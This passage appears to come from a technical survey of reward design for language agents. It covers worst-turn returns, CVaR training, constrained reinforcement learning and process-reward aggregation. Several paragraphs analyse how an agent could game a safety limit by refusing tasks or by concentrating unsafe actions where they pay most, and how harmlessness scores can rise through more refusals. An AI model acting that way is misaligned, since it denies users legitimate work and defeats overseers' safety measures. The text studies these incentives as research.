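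They are compatible with Pernot and Retault's result. A perfect critic would also have credited the lookups, because they are critical. Concentrating credit on fewer turns reduces noise if the omitted turns are routine, but loses signal if any of them are necessary. With a worst-turn return, the lowest score often falls on the last step of a harmful sequence. In the earlier file-deletion example, penalising only the last turn would leave the preparation unpenalised.

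Using the changes in the running minimum as rewards is a compromise, provided that each turn is credited with the sum of the changes from that turn onwards. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the five turns then receive 0.2, −0.7, −0.4, −0.4 and 0 before any baseline. The third turn is penalized as much as the fourth, where the failure occurred, while the fifth, which could not have caused it, receives no penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested this forward-looking credit with a progress score instead of a minimum, and it performed about as well as spreading the credit over all turns. They also recommend a control that places the same concentrated credit on random turns. Without it, an experimenter can't tell whether identifying the worst turn helped.

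### Correcting credit only where a turn is bad

A developer can also keep the return as it is and change the advantage only where the agent misbehaved. In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents whose reward depended on the final answer, and used simple rules to detect malformed tool calls and repeated searches. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in these faulty passages had a positive advantage, so training was making them more likely. *C3* makes these advantages negative, scales them by the severity of the fault and the model's confidence in the action, and leaves all other advantages unchanged.

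Across seven question-answering benchmarks, models trained with ordinary PPO answered 47.8% of questions correctly on average. Using the same detections as turn-level penalties lowered this to 47.1%, while correcting the advantages raised it to 50.2%. Repeated searches occurred in 0.16% of trajectories with ordinary PPO, 0.47% with the penalties and 0.06% with the correction. In a critic-based method such as PPO, a penalty also changes the advantages of neighbouring turns, which may explain why the penalties worked less well.

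Such a correction would limit the damage from false alarms if it were applied to safety. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of safe turns would distort the credit of about 1% of turns, whereas scoring by the worst turn would let it lower the return of 63% of safe 100-turn trajectories. But Jian and colleagues tested the correction on clumsy tool use, not harm. It also acts only on positive advantages and shrinks with them, so a password leak in a barely successful trajectory would receive almost no penalty. A safety version would need a minimum penalty for each detected harm, regardless of the reward for the rest of the trajectory.

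## Rare bad trajectories: quantiles, tail averages and constraints

Scoring each trajectory by its worst turn doesn't by itself make an agent cautious about rare disasters. Suppose the worst turn of policy X scores 1 in 99% of trajectories and 0 in the rest, while the worst turn of policy Y always scores 0.95. The expected worst-turn return is 0.99 for X and 0.95 for Y, so training pushes the agent toward X. X may be the better choice if a score of 0 means a badly formatted report. But if it means a deleted database, a developer who runs 10,000 tasks a day loses about 100 databases daily in return for slightly better work on the other tasks.

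Good trajectories can offset bad ones in the expected value, much as good turns can offset a bad one in the average-turn return. A developer who wants to prevent this has to replace the expected value with another risk measure.

### The worst case, quantiles and CVaR

The strictest risk measure is the minimum over trajectories, or worst case, which Matthias Heger proposed for reinforcement learning in 1994. It is of little use for comparing language agents, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. Nearly any agent that can run a delete command therefore has the same worst case. Samples also often miss the worst case. A disaster with a 1% chance of occurring in each trajectory is absent from 53% of batches of 64 trajectories.

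A quantile ignores a fixed share of the worst trajectories. If $R$ is the trajectory return and $\alpha$ is the share, called the *risk level*, the quantile is

$$q_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR averages over that share instead of ignoring it:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_\beta(R)\,d\beta$$

The table compares policy Y with three policies whose worst turn scores 0 in some trajectories and 1 in all others.

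| Policy | Expected value | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0 in 1% of trajectories | 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 in 4% of trajectories | 0.96 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 in 6% of trajectories | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y: always 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A disaster with a probability of 4% lies entirely within the 5% that the quantile leaves out, so the quantile stays at 1, and would even if the disaster scored −100. The CVaR falls to 0.20, and with a score of −100 it would fall to −79.8. Y has a higher CVaR than X at any risk level below 20%.

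Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition only for continuous distributions. The restriction matters when many trajectories have the same return. In the second row, every return is at or below the quantile of 1, so the simpler definition gives the ordinary average, 0.96.

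CVaR over trajectories can still hide a single terrible turn if each trajectory is scored by its average turn. Suppose 4% of 100-turn trajectories contain one turn that scores 0, and all other turns score 0.9. If the return is the average turn score, the 5% CVaR (the mean return of the worst 5% of trajectories) is 0.893, barely below the 0.9 of an agent that never has such a turn. If the return is the worst turn score, the 5% CVaR is 0.18. A developer who worries about one terrible turn in a few trajectories needs both the minimum within each trajectory and a tail measure across trajectories.

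With scores of only 0 and 1, however, CVaR adds less than it seems to. If a share $p$ of trajectories contains an unsafe turn, the expected worst-turn return is $1-p$ and

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

Both rise as $p$ falls, so they never rank two policies in opposite orders. X and Y conflict only because Y's turns score slightly below 1. The CVaR is also 0 whenever $p$ is at least $\alpha$, so an agent that fails in 6% of trajectories gets the same score as one that fails in 60%.

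### Time inconsistency

The plan with the best CVaR before a task begins may not have the best CVaR partway through. Suppose an agent has to clean up a database. In 95% of tasks a recent backup exists and the return is 1. In the other 5% the backup is missing, and the agent can either stop and ask the user, which returns 0.6, or carry on, which returns 0.9 with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%.

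Before the task begins, the worst 5% of trajectories are those without a backup. The 5% CVaR of each plan is therefore its average return in those trajectories, which is 0.81 for carrying on and 0.6 for asking, so CVaR favours carrying on. Once the agent finds that the backup is missing, only the remaining outcomes count. The worst 5% of the outcomes of carrying on all return 0, so the 5% CVaR now favours asking. This reversal is called *time inconsistency*. The expected value doesn't have this problem, since it favours carrying on at both points.

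The plan to carry on loses the database in 0.5% of all trajectories. If that is too often, the developer has chosen too high a risk level. At any level below 1.5%, asking is the best plan from the start.

Luo and colleagues distinguish *static* risk, which applies to the total return as seen from the start, from *dynamic* risk, which is recalculated at every step from the risk of what follows. Dynamic CVaR ranks asking above carrying on at both points, but it gives the plan to carry on a value of 0 from the start because of an outcome that occurs in only 0.5% of trajectories. Over a long task with many such steps, the measure can become far more pessimistic than its nominal level suggests.

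As a shortcut, some algorithms choose at each step the action with the best CVaR of the remaining return. According to Luo and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that this method can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

Static CVaR can be made consistent through an equivalent formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_k \left\{ k - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(k - R,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

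For a fixed threshold $k$, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below $k$, which is an ordinary expected value. With $k = 0.9$ and the backup missing, the expected shortfall is 0.3 for asking and 0.09 for carrying on, so the agent keeps to its original plan. To calculate the shortfall, the agent has to track its return so far, which for a worst-turn return is the running minimum, as in the earlier section on value functions.

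### Learning from the worst trajectories in a batch

The usual way to train on CVaR is a policy gradient that uses only the worst trajectories in each batch. For $N$ trajectories with returns $R_i$ and an estimated quantile $\hat q_\alpha$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q_\alpha} (R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

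With 64 trajectories and a 5% level, the estimated quantile is the fourth-lowest return. The trajectory with that return gets a weight of 0, so only the three below it contribute. If the four lowest returns are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the weights before dividing by $\alpha N$ are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. The developer would have to generate 1,280 trajectories for 64 to fall within the 5% tail.

All these weights are negative or zero, so the update makes the actions in bad trajectories less likely but never directly reinforces an action from a good one. With a worst-turn return, the method uses even less information. If each trajectory has 100 turns, only four of the 6,400 turn scores determine the size of the update.

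### Blindness to success

Discarding the good trajectories can stop learning altogether. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this *blindness to success* and demonstrates it in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return because the expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, but the long path avoids the guard and has the better 5% CVaR.

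An agent that wanders without reaching either the target or the guard always returns −32. Early in training, such episodes fill the worst 5% of the batch, so $R_i - \hat q_\alpha$ is 0 for every episode in the tail and the gradient vanishes. In Greenberg and colleagues' experiment, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these successful episodes lay outside the tail, so none of them contributed to the gradient.

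#### The theorem

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a *tail barrier* of width $\beta$ if all its quantiles up to $\beta$ are equal. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, training can continue only if a batch happens to contain unusually few trajectories from the barrier. They prove that the probability of this happening at any point in $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

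With a level of 5%, a barrier of 25% and 400 trajectories per batch, the probability of an escape at any point in a million steps is below one in ten million. A larger batch makes an escape less likely because its share of barrier trajectories is closer to the true share. Escapes are still rare with smaller batches. With 64 trajectories, an escape requires that at most three come from the barrier, which happens in about one batch in 55,000.

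Worst-turn returns are especially prone to such barriers. If turns score only 0 or 1 and more than 5% of trajectories contain an unsafe turn, the lowest 5% of returns are all 0. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% per turn has an unsafe turn in 9.5% of its 100-turn trajectories. Training on the lowest 5% of returns then gets a gradient from only about 13% of batches of 64 trajectories. Scoring errors can also create a barrier. If a judge wrongly scores 1% of safe turns as 0, as in the previous section, the lowest 5% of returns in 100-turn tasks are all 0 however well the agent behaves.

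When scores are either 0 or 1, there is little reason to train on the CVaR of the worst-turn return, because the expected value ranks policies in the same order and has no flat region.

#### The remedy and its experiments

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training at a risk level of 100%, so that the whole batch contributes, and gradually lowers the level, reaching the target after 80% of training. On its own, this would teach the agent the short path through the maze, because it gives too much weight to the average for most of training.

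The second part learns during training which harsh conditions lead to low returns, such as a guard who is usually present, and generates more episodes under them. Each episode gets a weight that corrects for how much more often its conditions occur in training than in reality. The agent can therefore learn from successful episodes in harsh conditions.

In the maze, each part failed on its own, but the combination learned the long path. In the second experiment, a driving game, the agent follows an erratic driver who brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% at each decision. At a 1% risk level, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and eliminated the rare collisions seen with the agent trained on expected return. The standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy and did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR.

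In the third experiment, an agent allocated servers to user requests, whose rate suddenly doubled in about one of every 72 one-hour episodes. The ordinary agent kept four servers by default, and the standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more when needed. Its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower than the ordinary agent's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary agent's and 33% lower than the standard CVaR agent's.

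The method requires control over training conditions. Developers of language agents often have some, since they can make test environments include missing backups, failing tools and hostile web pages more often than in practice. But without the corrective weights, the agent would learn to behave as if such conditions were common.

### Using the trajectories outside the tail

Luo and colleagues avoid the need to control the environment. They combine an ordinary policy, which learns from every trajectory, with an adjustable one trained on CVaR:

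$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^n$ is the ordinary policy, $\pi'$ is the adjustable one, and the weight $w(s)$ varies with the state. The idea is that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. In a version of the maze, the adjustable policy received a high weight only near the start, where the agent chooses between the paths. After that, the ordinary policy already took the right actions. The method helps less when caution requires different behaviour throughout a task.

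Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Their objective is

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_\beta(R)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$. The two terms are equal, so the weight $\omega$ doesn't change what the agent is meant to achieve. It changes how the agent learns, because quantiles obey a recursion similar to Bellman's equation, and a learner can update them from every trajectory. They don't train on a single quantile because it ignores outcomes further into the tail.

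They tested the method on three tasks where cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. In a maze, the short path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward. In a simulated spacecraft landing, touching down on the right-hand half of the ground adds noise to the reward. In the third task, the agent balances a pendulum and should stay out of a noisy region. The risk level was 10% in the maze and 20% in the other two tasks. They trained each method with ten random seeds, using 20 trajectories per update. With so few trajectories, the standard CVaR gradient in the maze normally gives nonzero weight to only one.

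The standard gradient failed in the maze, while the combined method quickly settled on the long path. In the landing task, the combined method was the only one that nearly always landed on the quiet side, and it had the highest CVaR. The mixture of policies improved only slightly on the standard gradient there. In the pendulum task, the standard gradient learned to be cautious, but slowly. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. In two of the three tasks, they reduce $\omega$ to zero during training, so the final phase uses only the standard gradient.

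*Return capping*, one of the methods they compare against, is simple enough to use with almost any training algorithm. It replaces each return with $\min(R, k)$ and maximises the expected value. This is equivalent to minimising the expected shortfall below $k$, so every trajectory can contribute. With worst-turn returns and a cap of 0.95, policy X averages 0.94 and policy Y 0.95. Training now favours Y, because X's scores of 1 no longer make up for its disasters.

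The cap is hard to choose because, to match a given CVaR level, it has to equal the corresponding quantile of the best policy's returns, which the developer rarely knows in advance. Luo and Delage could supply the right value in the maze, where return capping achieved high returns but still didn't find the cautious path with every seed.

### Language models: the tail of answers or of prompts

Researchers have also used CVaR to train language models that give a single answer to each prompt. Each answer gets one score at the end, so CVaR measures risk across answers or prompts, not across turns.

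In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) fill each batch with answers to different prompts and train on those with the lowest returns, so this tail mixes bad answers with difficult prompts. Like Greenberg and colleagues, they start with the full batch and gradually narrow it to the tail. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to complete film reviews positively and to continue potentially toxic text without toxicity.

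Averaged over the most difficult of 5,000 test prompts, film-review scores were −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 with risk-averse training, where higher is more positive. The same averages on two toxicity tasks rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. The film-review scores varied widely between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse model also predicted held-out reviews slightly less well. Because these scores are averages over difficult prompts, they don't measure how bad the model's rare worst answers are.

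Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead define the tail separately for each prompt:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x, Y)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is the model's answer, and $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The objective averages over prompts and is risk-averse only over the answers to each prompt. Liu and colleagues' model takes the risk level as an extra input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining it. For comparison, they also trained separate models at fixed risk levels with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outcomes for a model with 70 million parameters, and higher scores are better.

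| Risk level in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

In the harmlessness task, training on the worst 10% greatly improved scores in the tail and barely lowered them elsewhere. In the film-review task, better tail scores came with lower scores over the worst 80%, though the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25. The single adjustable model nearly matched the best fixed models, with 8.54 and 9.19 for harmlessness. These scores measure only harmlessness, so a model could also raise them by refusing more often.

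Whether prompts are pooled or treated separately affects which failures training can correct. Suppose answers to one prompt always score between 0.1 and 0.3, while answers to another usually score 0.9 but occasionally 0.4. A pooled 5% tail may contain only answers to the first prompt, and in that case the 0.4 answers to the second don't affect training. Separate tails would include them, but the model would also train on prompts whose worst answers are already good.

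As with prompts, the tail can be computed separately for each agent task or across all tasks together. GRPO often makes only a few attempts at each task. With eight attempts, a 5% tail is less than half a trajectory. A separate tail for each task would need at least 20 attempts to contain one trajectory, and preferably many more. Pooling the tasks requires fewer attempts per task, but the tail may then reflect which tasks are hard instead of where the agent was careless.

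### Limits on unsafe behaviour

All the objectives so far combine everything the developer cares about into one number. *Constrained reinforcement learning* instead keeps task reward and safety separate and maximises the first subject to a limit on the second:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The cost $C$ might be the number of unsafe turns in a trajectory, and $d$ is the limit on its expected value. A common way to train under this constraint is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] - \mu\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$ while adjusting the multiplier $\mu$. When the measured cost is above $d$, $\mu$ rises, which increases the penalty for unsafe turns. When it is below $d$, $\mu$ falls, though never below zero.

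With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess how large it should be. If each unsafe turn subtracts 2 points and a forbidden shortcut earns 3 points of extra task reward, the agent gains by taking the shortcut in every task. With a limit of 0.1 expected unsafe turns per task, it can take the shortcut in at most one task in ten on average. A limit also removes the incentive to do nothing that a worst-turn return creates. A refusal meets the limit but earns no task reward, so any policy that stays within the limit and gets work done scores higher.

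Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both object to limits on *expected* harm, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. This is literally true when the cost can be negative. If nine answers have a harm score of −1 and the tenth has a score of 9, the average is 0. A count of unsafe turns can't be negative, so a safe trajectory can't earn credit in this way. However, a limit on the expected count still allows very different patterns of harm:

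| Measure | One unsafe turn in 10% of trajectories | Ten unsafe turns in 1% of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsafe turns | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any unsafe turn | 10% | 1% |
| Average number in the worst 5% of trajectories | 1 | 2 |
| Highest number in a trajectory | 1 | 10 |

Both policies meet a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of unsafe turns. Only the second meets a limit of 5% on the probability of any unsafe turn, and only the first meets a limit of 1.5 on the average number of unsafe turns in the worst 5% of trajectories. The right limit depends on whether further unsafe turns add to the harm, as does the choice between the minimum and the sum.

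When turns score 0 or 1, a developer can limit the probability of any unsafe turn by constraining the worst-turn return while the agent maximises task reward. The developer can instead limit the expected number of unsafe turns, which is never smaller than that probability and is simpler for the learner to handle because it is an ordinary sum. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of trajectories contain an unsafe turn.

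An agent can meet a limit without becoming safer at its work. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.1% per turn and can't reduce it. It can keep the probability of any unsafe turn at 5% by attempting only some of its tasks and refusing the rest. It could attempt about 53% of them if each takes 100 turns, or 8% if each takes 1,000. The limit is also an average over tasks, so the agent can concentrate its unsafe behaviour in the tasks where that behaviour brings the most reward. If 2% of tasks involve medical records, an agent could act unsafely in half of them and still meet an overall limit of 1%. A developer can set a separate limit for medical tasks, but then needs enough medical trajectories to measure whether the agent meets it.

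Compliance with a strict limit is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of trajectories are unsafe, a developer needs about 300 trajectories with no unsafe turn. A training batch is usually smaller, so training adjusts the multiplier using noisy estimates, and the finished agent may not meet the limit. PPO-Lag, a multiplier method of this kind, had a very high cost on one of Rao and colleagues' control tasks.

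False alarms can also make a limit on the share of flagged trajectories impossible to meet. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, a perfectly safe agent will exceed a 5% limit once its trajectories run longer than five turns. On longer tasks, the multiplier keeps rising until the agent refuses most of them. A limit on the expected number of unsafe turns is easier to correct, because a developer who has measured the judge's false alarm rate can subtract the expected number of false flags from the count.

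## Experiments that rank finished answers by their step scores

*Best-of-N* selection compares ways of aggregating step scores without training a model on the combined scores. A language model writes N answers to the same question, and a process reward model scores every step. The experimenter combines each answer's step scores into one number, keeps the answer with the highest number and checks whether its final result is correct. Repeating this with the same answers and step scores but a different aggregation isolates the effect of the aggregation. That effect is hard to isolate when a developer trains an agent with a new aggregation, because the agent's behaviour changes along with its scores.

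Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because their results are easy to check. The steps are short passages of reasoning, which correspond to an agent's turns. The baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common result and needs no scorer. The upper limit for any ranking is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the N. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* uses eight answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting reached 66.2% and the upper limit was 74.7%, so even a perfect ranking could gain only 8.5 percentage points over voting.

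### Two meanings of a step score

The first results conflicted. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that the minimum and the product of the step scores worked about equally well. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that the score of the last step alone worked better than either. Lightman and colleagues had trained their scorer on human labels for each step, while Snell and colleagues had trained theirs on estimates of how often a model reached the right answer from each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* attributes the conflict to this difference, because human labels produce judgements of a step's correctness while the estimated labels produce forecasts of the final result.

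Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define their scores as judgements of correctness and model the position of the first error in a solution. If $c_t$ is the score of step $t$, the probability that a solution of $n$ steps contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} c_t$$

where each score assumes that the earlier steps were correct. The product therefore has an exact meaning for such scores. The minimum is an upper bound on the same probability, and comes close to it when one step is much more doubtful than the rest.

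A forecast, by contrast, can be low for a correct step. Suppose the first step on a hard problem is correct, but only two of eight attempts to continue from it succeed. The step then gets a forecast of 0.25. The following made-up example compares two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Forecasts after steps 1 to 4 | Minimum | Product | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by a difficult route | 0.25, 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
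| Wrong | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The minimum and the product both select the wrong solution. The 0.10 is a forecast, so it means only that most attempts fail from that point, although this one succeeded. It would be good evidence of a mistake if it were a judgement of correctness.

The same distinction applies to agents. When a judge scores whether each command is safe, the lowest score identifies the worst command. But if the scores forecast whether the task will end well, the lowest score penalises an agent for having been in a difficult position, even if it handled the position perfectly.

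Developers can bring a forecast closer to a judgement of correctness by choosing how to turn it into a label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* tested how many of eight completions should have to succeed for a step to be labelled correct. The scorer worked best when one success was enough, and got worse as the threshold rose. With a threshold of one, the first step in the example counts as fully correct.

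### How much the meaning matters in practice

The paper then compared three aggregations across scorers trained on different labels. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the seven benchmarks. "Completions" means the labels came from continuing the solution several times.

| Scorer | Source of step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Completions | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
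| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Completions | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Completions | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Completions | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Completions, confirmed by a judge model | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Completions, confirmed by a judge model | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

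In the last three rows, the product and the minimum both beat the last step, which fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, the last step should do best in the first four rows, but it does so in only one. Much of this discrepancy comes from one benchmark, the multiple-choice MMLU STEM. There, the Mistral-based scorer selected a correct answer 64.0% of the time with the last step and 69.5% with the product. For three of the four scorers, the last step has the highest average over the other six benchmarks.

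With answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, however, using the last step's score didn't give the highest average across the seven benchmarks for any of the four scorers. The distinction between judgements and forecasts is sound in theory, but it only loosely predicts which aggregation works best for a given scorer.

The differences are also small, with the best and worst aggregations in any row of the table at most 1.8 points apart. Only the two scorers in the bottom rows beat majority voting, and the smaller of the two beats it with the product or the minimum but not with the last step.

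The differences are small partly because the aggregations often use the same number. Four of the scorers examined in the paper, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, each gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which makes the minimum and the last score identical. According to the paper, this suggests that the scores depend mostly on the final answer and little on the reasoning before it.

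### Averages, maxima and geometric means

In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared ranking answers by the average, minimum, product and maximum of their step scores. Their scorer reads each solution both forwards and backwards, so it can use later steps to detect an earlier mistake. They tested 54 configurations, covering every combination of three models that wrote answers, three base models for the scorer, three training objectives and two benchmarks. In each, they ranked between 8 and 128 answers per question.

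Ranking answers by their average step score selected a correct one 47.45% of the time across all configurations, compared with 47.34% for the minimum, 47.01% for the product and 45.88% for the maximum. The average did best for five of the nine pairs of answering model and scorer base model, the minimum for three and the maximum for one. On one benchmark, which has 500 questions, a difference of 0.1 points is half a question. Zhang, Gao and colleagues still chose the minimum as their default because a single error invalidates a proof.

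The maximum scores a solution by its best step, so it should be a very poor guide to whether the solution contains an error. But it loses only about 1.5 points, which suggests that step scores within a solution tend to be high or low together. If all the steps in each solution had the same score, the average, minimum and maximum would rank the solutions identically.

Better step scores made a much larger difference than the choice of aggregation. Reading in both directions raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the base model, while the average, the minimum and the product differed by at most 0.4 points. In one example, a solution guesses a wrong formula in its second step and then appears to prove it. The scorer that reads only forwards gave the five steps 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, so no aggregation of these scores would reveal the error. The bidirectional scorer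 gave them 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.17. The minimum of these is 0.01 and the average is 0.37, and either is low enough to reject the solution.

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of rules on problems that require reading a diagram or a table. The main rule is the *geometric mean*, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ step scores. It ranks solutions of equal length exactly as the product does, but doesn't penalize a solution for having more steps. The rules were used to choose among eight solutions from models of three sizes. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

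| Rule | 8B model | 26B model | 38B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer without ranking | 32.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| Share of the solution before the first error | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of steps judged correct | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Score for unbroken runs of correct steps | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Average with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

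The geometric mean came first at every size, by at most half a point. Part of that lead probably comes from how the method prepares its scores. Before ranking, it checks a solution's visual claims against facts extracted from the image, and if the claims look unreliable, it shrinks the scores of the steps that depend on them towards a neutral value. This doesn't affect the share of steps judged correct, which depends only on whether each score is positive or negative. The comparison didn't include the plain minimum.

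Wang and colleagues also combine the visual claims with a geometric mean, so that one unsupported claim sharply lowers the reliability of the whole solution. The drop is smaller when there are more claims. Their formula replaces a support score of 0 with one millionth to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If one claim has no support and all others have full support, the reliability is 0.25 with ten claims but 0.87 with 100. The geometric mean therefore penalizes a single failure heavily in a short solution, but in a long agent trajectory good turns can offset most of the penalty, much as they do under an average.

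### Learning step scores from the weakest link

These experiments all require an existing step scorer. Labeling steps takes much more work than checking final answers. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use an aggregation to learn the step scores from final outcomes. Their scorer estimates $p_t$, the probability that the solution through step $t$ contains an error. An error stays in the solution once it appears, so the correct values for a five-step solution that goes wrong at the fourth step are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. A solution contains an error exactly when the highest of these values is 1.

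Jia and colleagues first tried the obvious training method. They used the highest error probability the scorer gave to any step, $\max_t p_t$, as the predicted probability that the solution was wrong, then adjusted the scorer by comparing this prediction with the actual outcome. The scorer's ability to find the first error improved for a while and then collapsed. After training, its error probabilities in wrong solutions stayed near zero until the final step, where they rose sharply.

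A scorer that outputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 has the same maximum as one that outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so training on the outcome doesn't push the scorer to locate the actual error. A wrong solution is also easiest to recognise at the last position, where the complete answer is available. The strict maximum therefore produces a scorer that judges final answers but gives uninformative step scores.

#### The softened version

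The method that worked replaces the maximum with the mirror image of the soft minimum:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

If each step's score is $r_t = 1 - p_t$, then $\hat p$ is 1 minus the soft minimum of those scores at temperature $\alpha$. Every position now has some weight, so the scorer can improve its prediction by also marking the earlier positions that contain the error.

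| Scorer's output for the wrong solution | Maximum | Softened, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Softened, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the opposite risk, since a scorer that marks every position as wrong makes a perfect prediction for this solution. Training discourages this because correct opening steps also occur in correct solutions, where marking them as wrong raises the loss. At $\alpha = 1$, the incentive to mark correct steps as wrong is much stronger, because even the right output gives a prediction of only 0.64. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small temperature, the scorer with the lowest expected loss marks exactly the right positions. The proof assumes that correct openings don't occur almost exclusively in wrong solutions. In practice, a very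 small temperature brings back the problem of the maximum, since almost all the weight falls on one position and the others get hardly any signal.

Another problem is that changing one score also changes all the weights, which can push some scores in the wrong direction, as derived earlier for the soft minimum. Training on a wrong solution can therefore lower error probabilities that are already low, so an early mistake about where the error lies reinforces itself. Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they update the scorer, so each position has a positive slope equal to its weight. This raised the scorer's average result from 62.5 to 64.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a scorer locates the first error or recognises that there is none.

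#### Results and the choice of temperature

With only final outcomes as labels, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench using a 7-billion-parameter model, while the best alternative scored 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. These runs used a temperature of 1, which makes the aggregation closer to an average than to a maximum, so they are weak evidence for the strict weakest-link principle.

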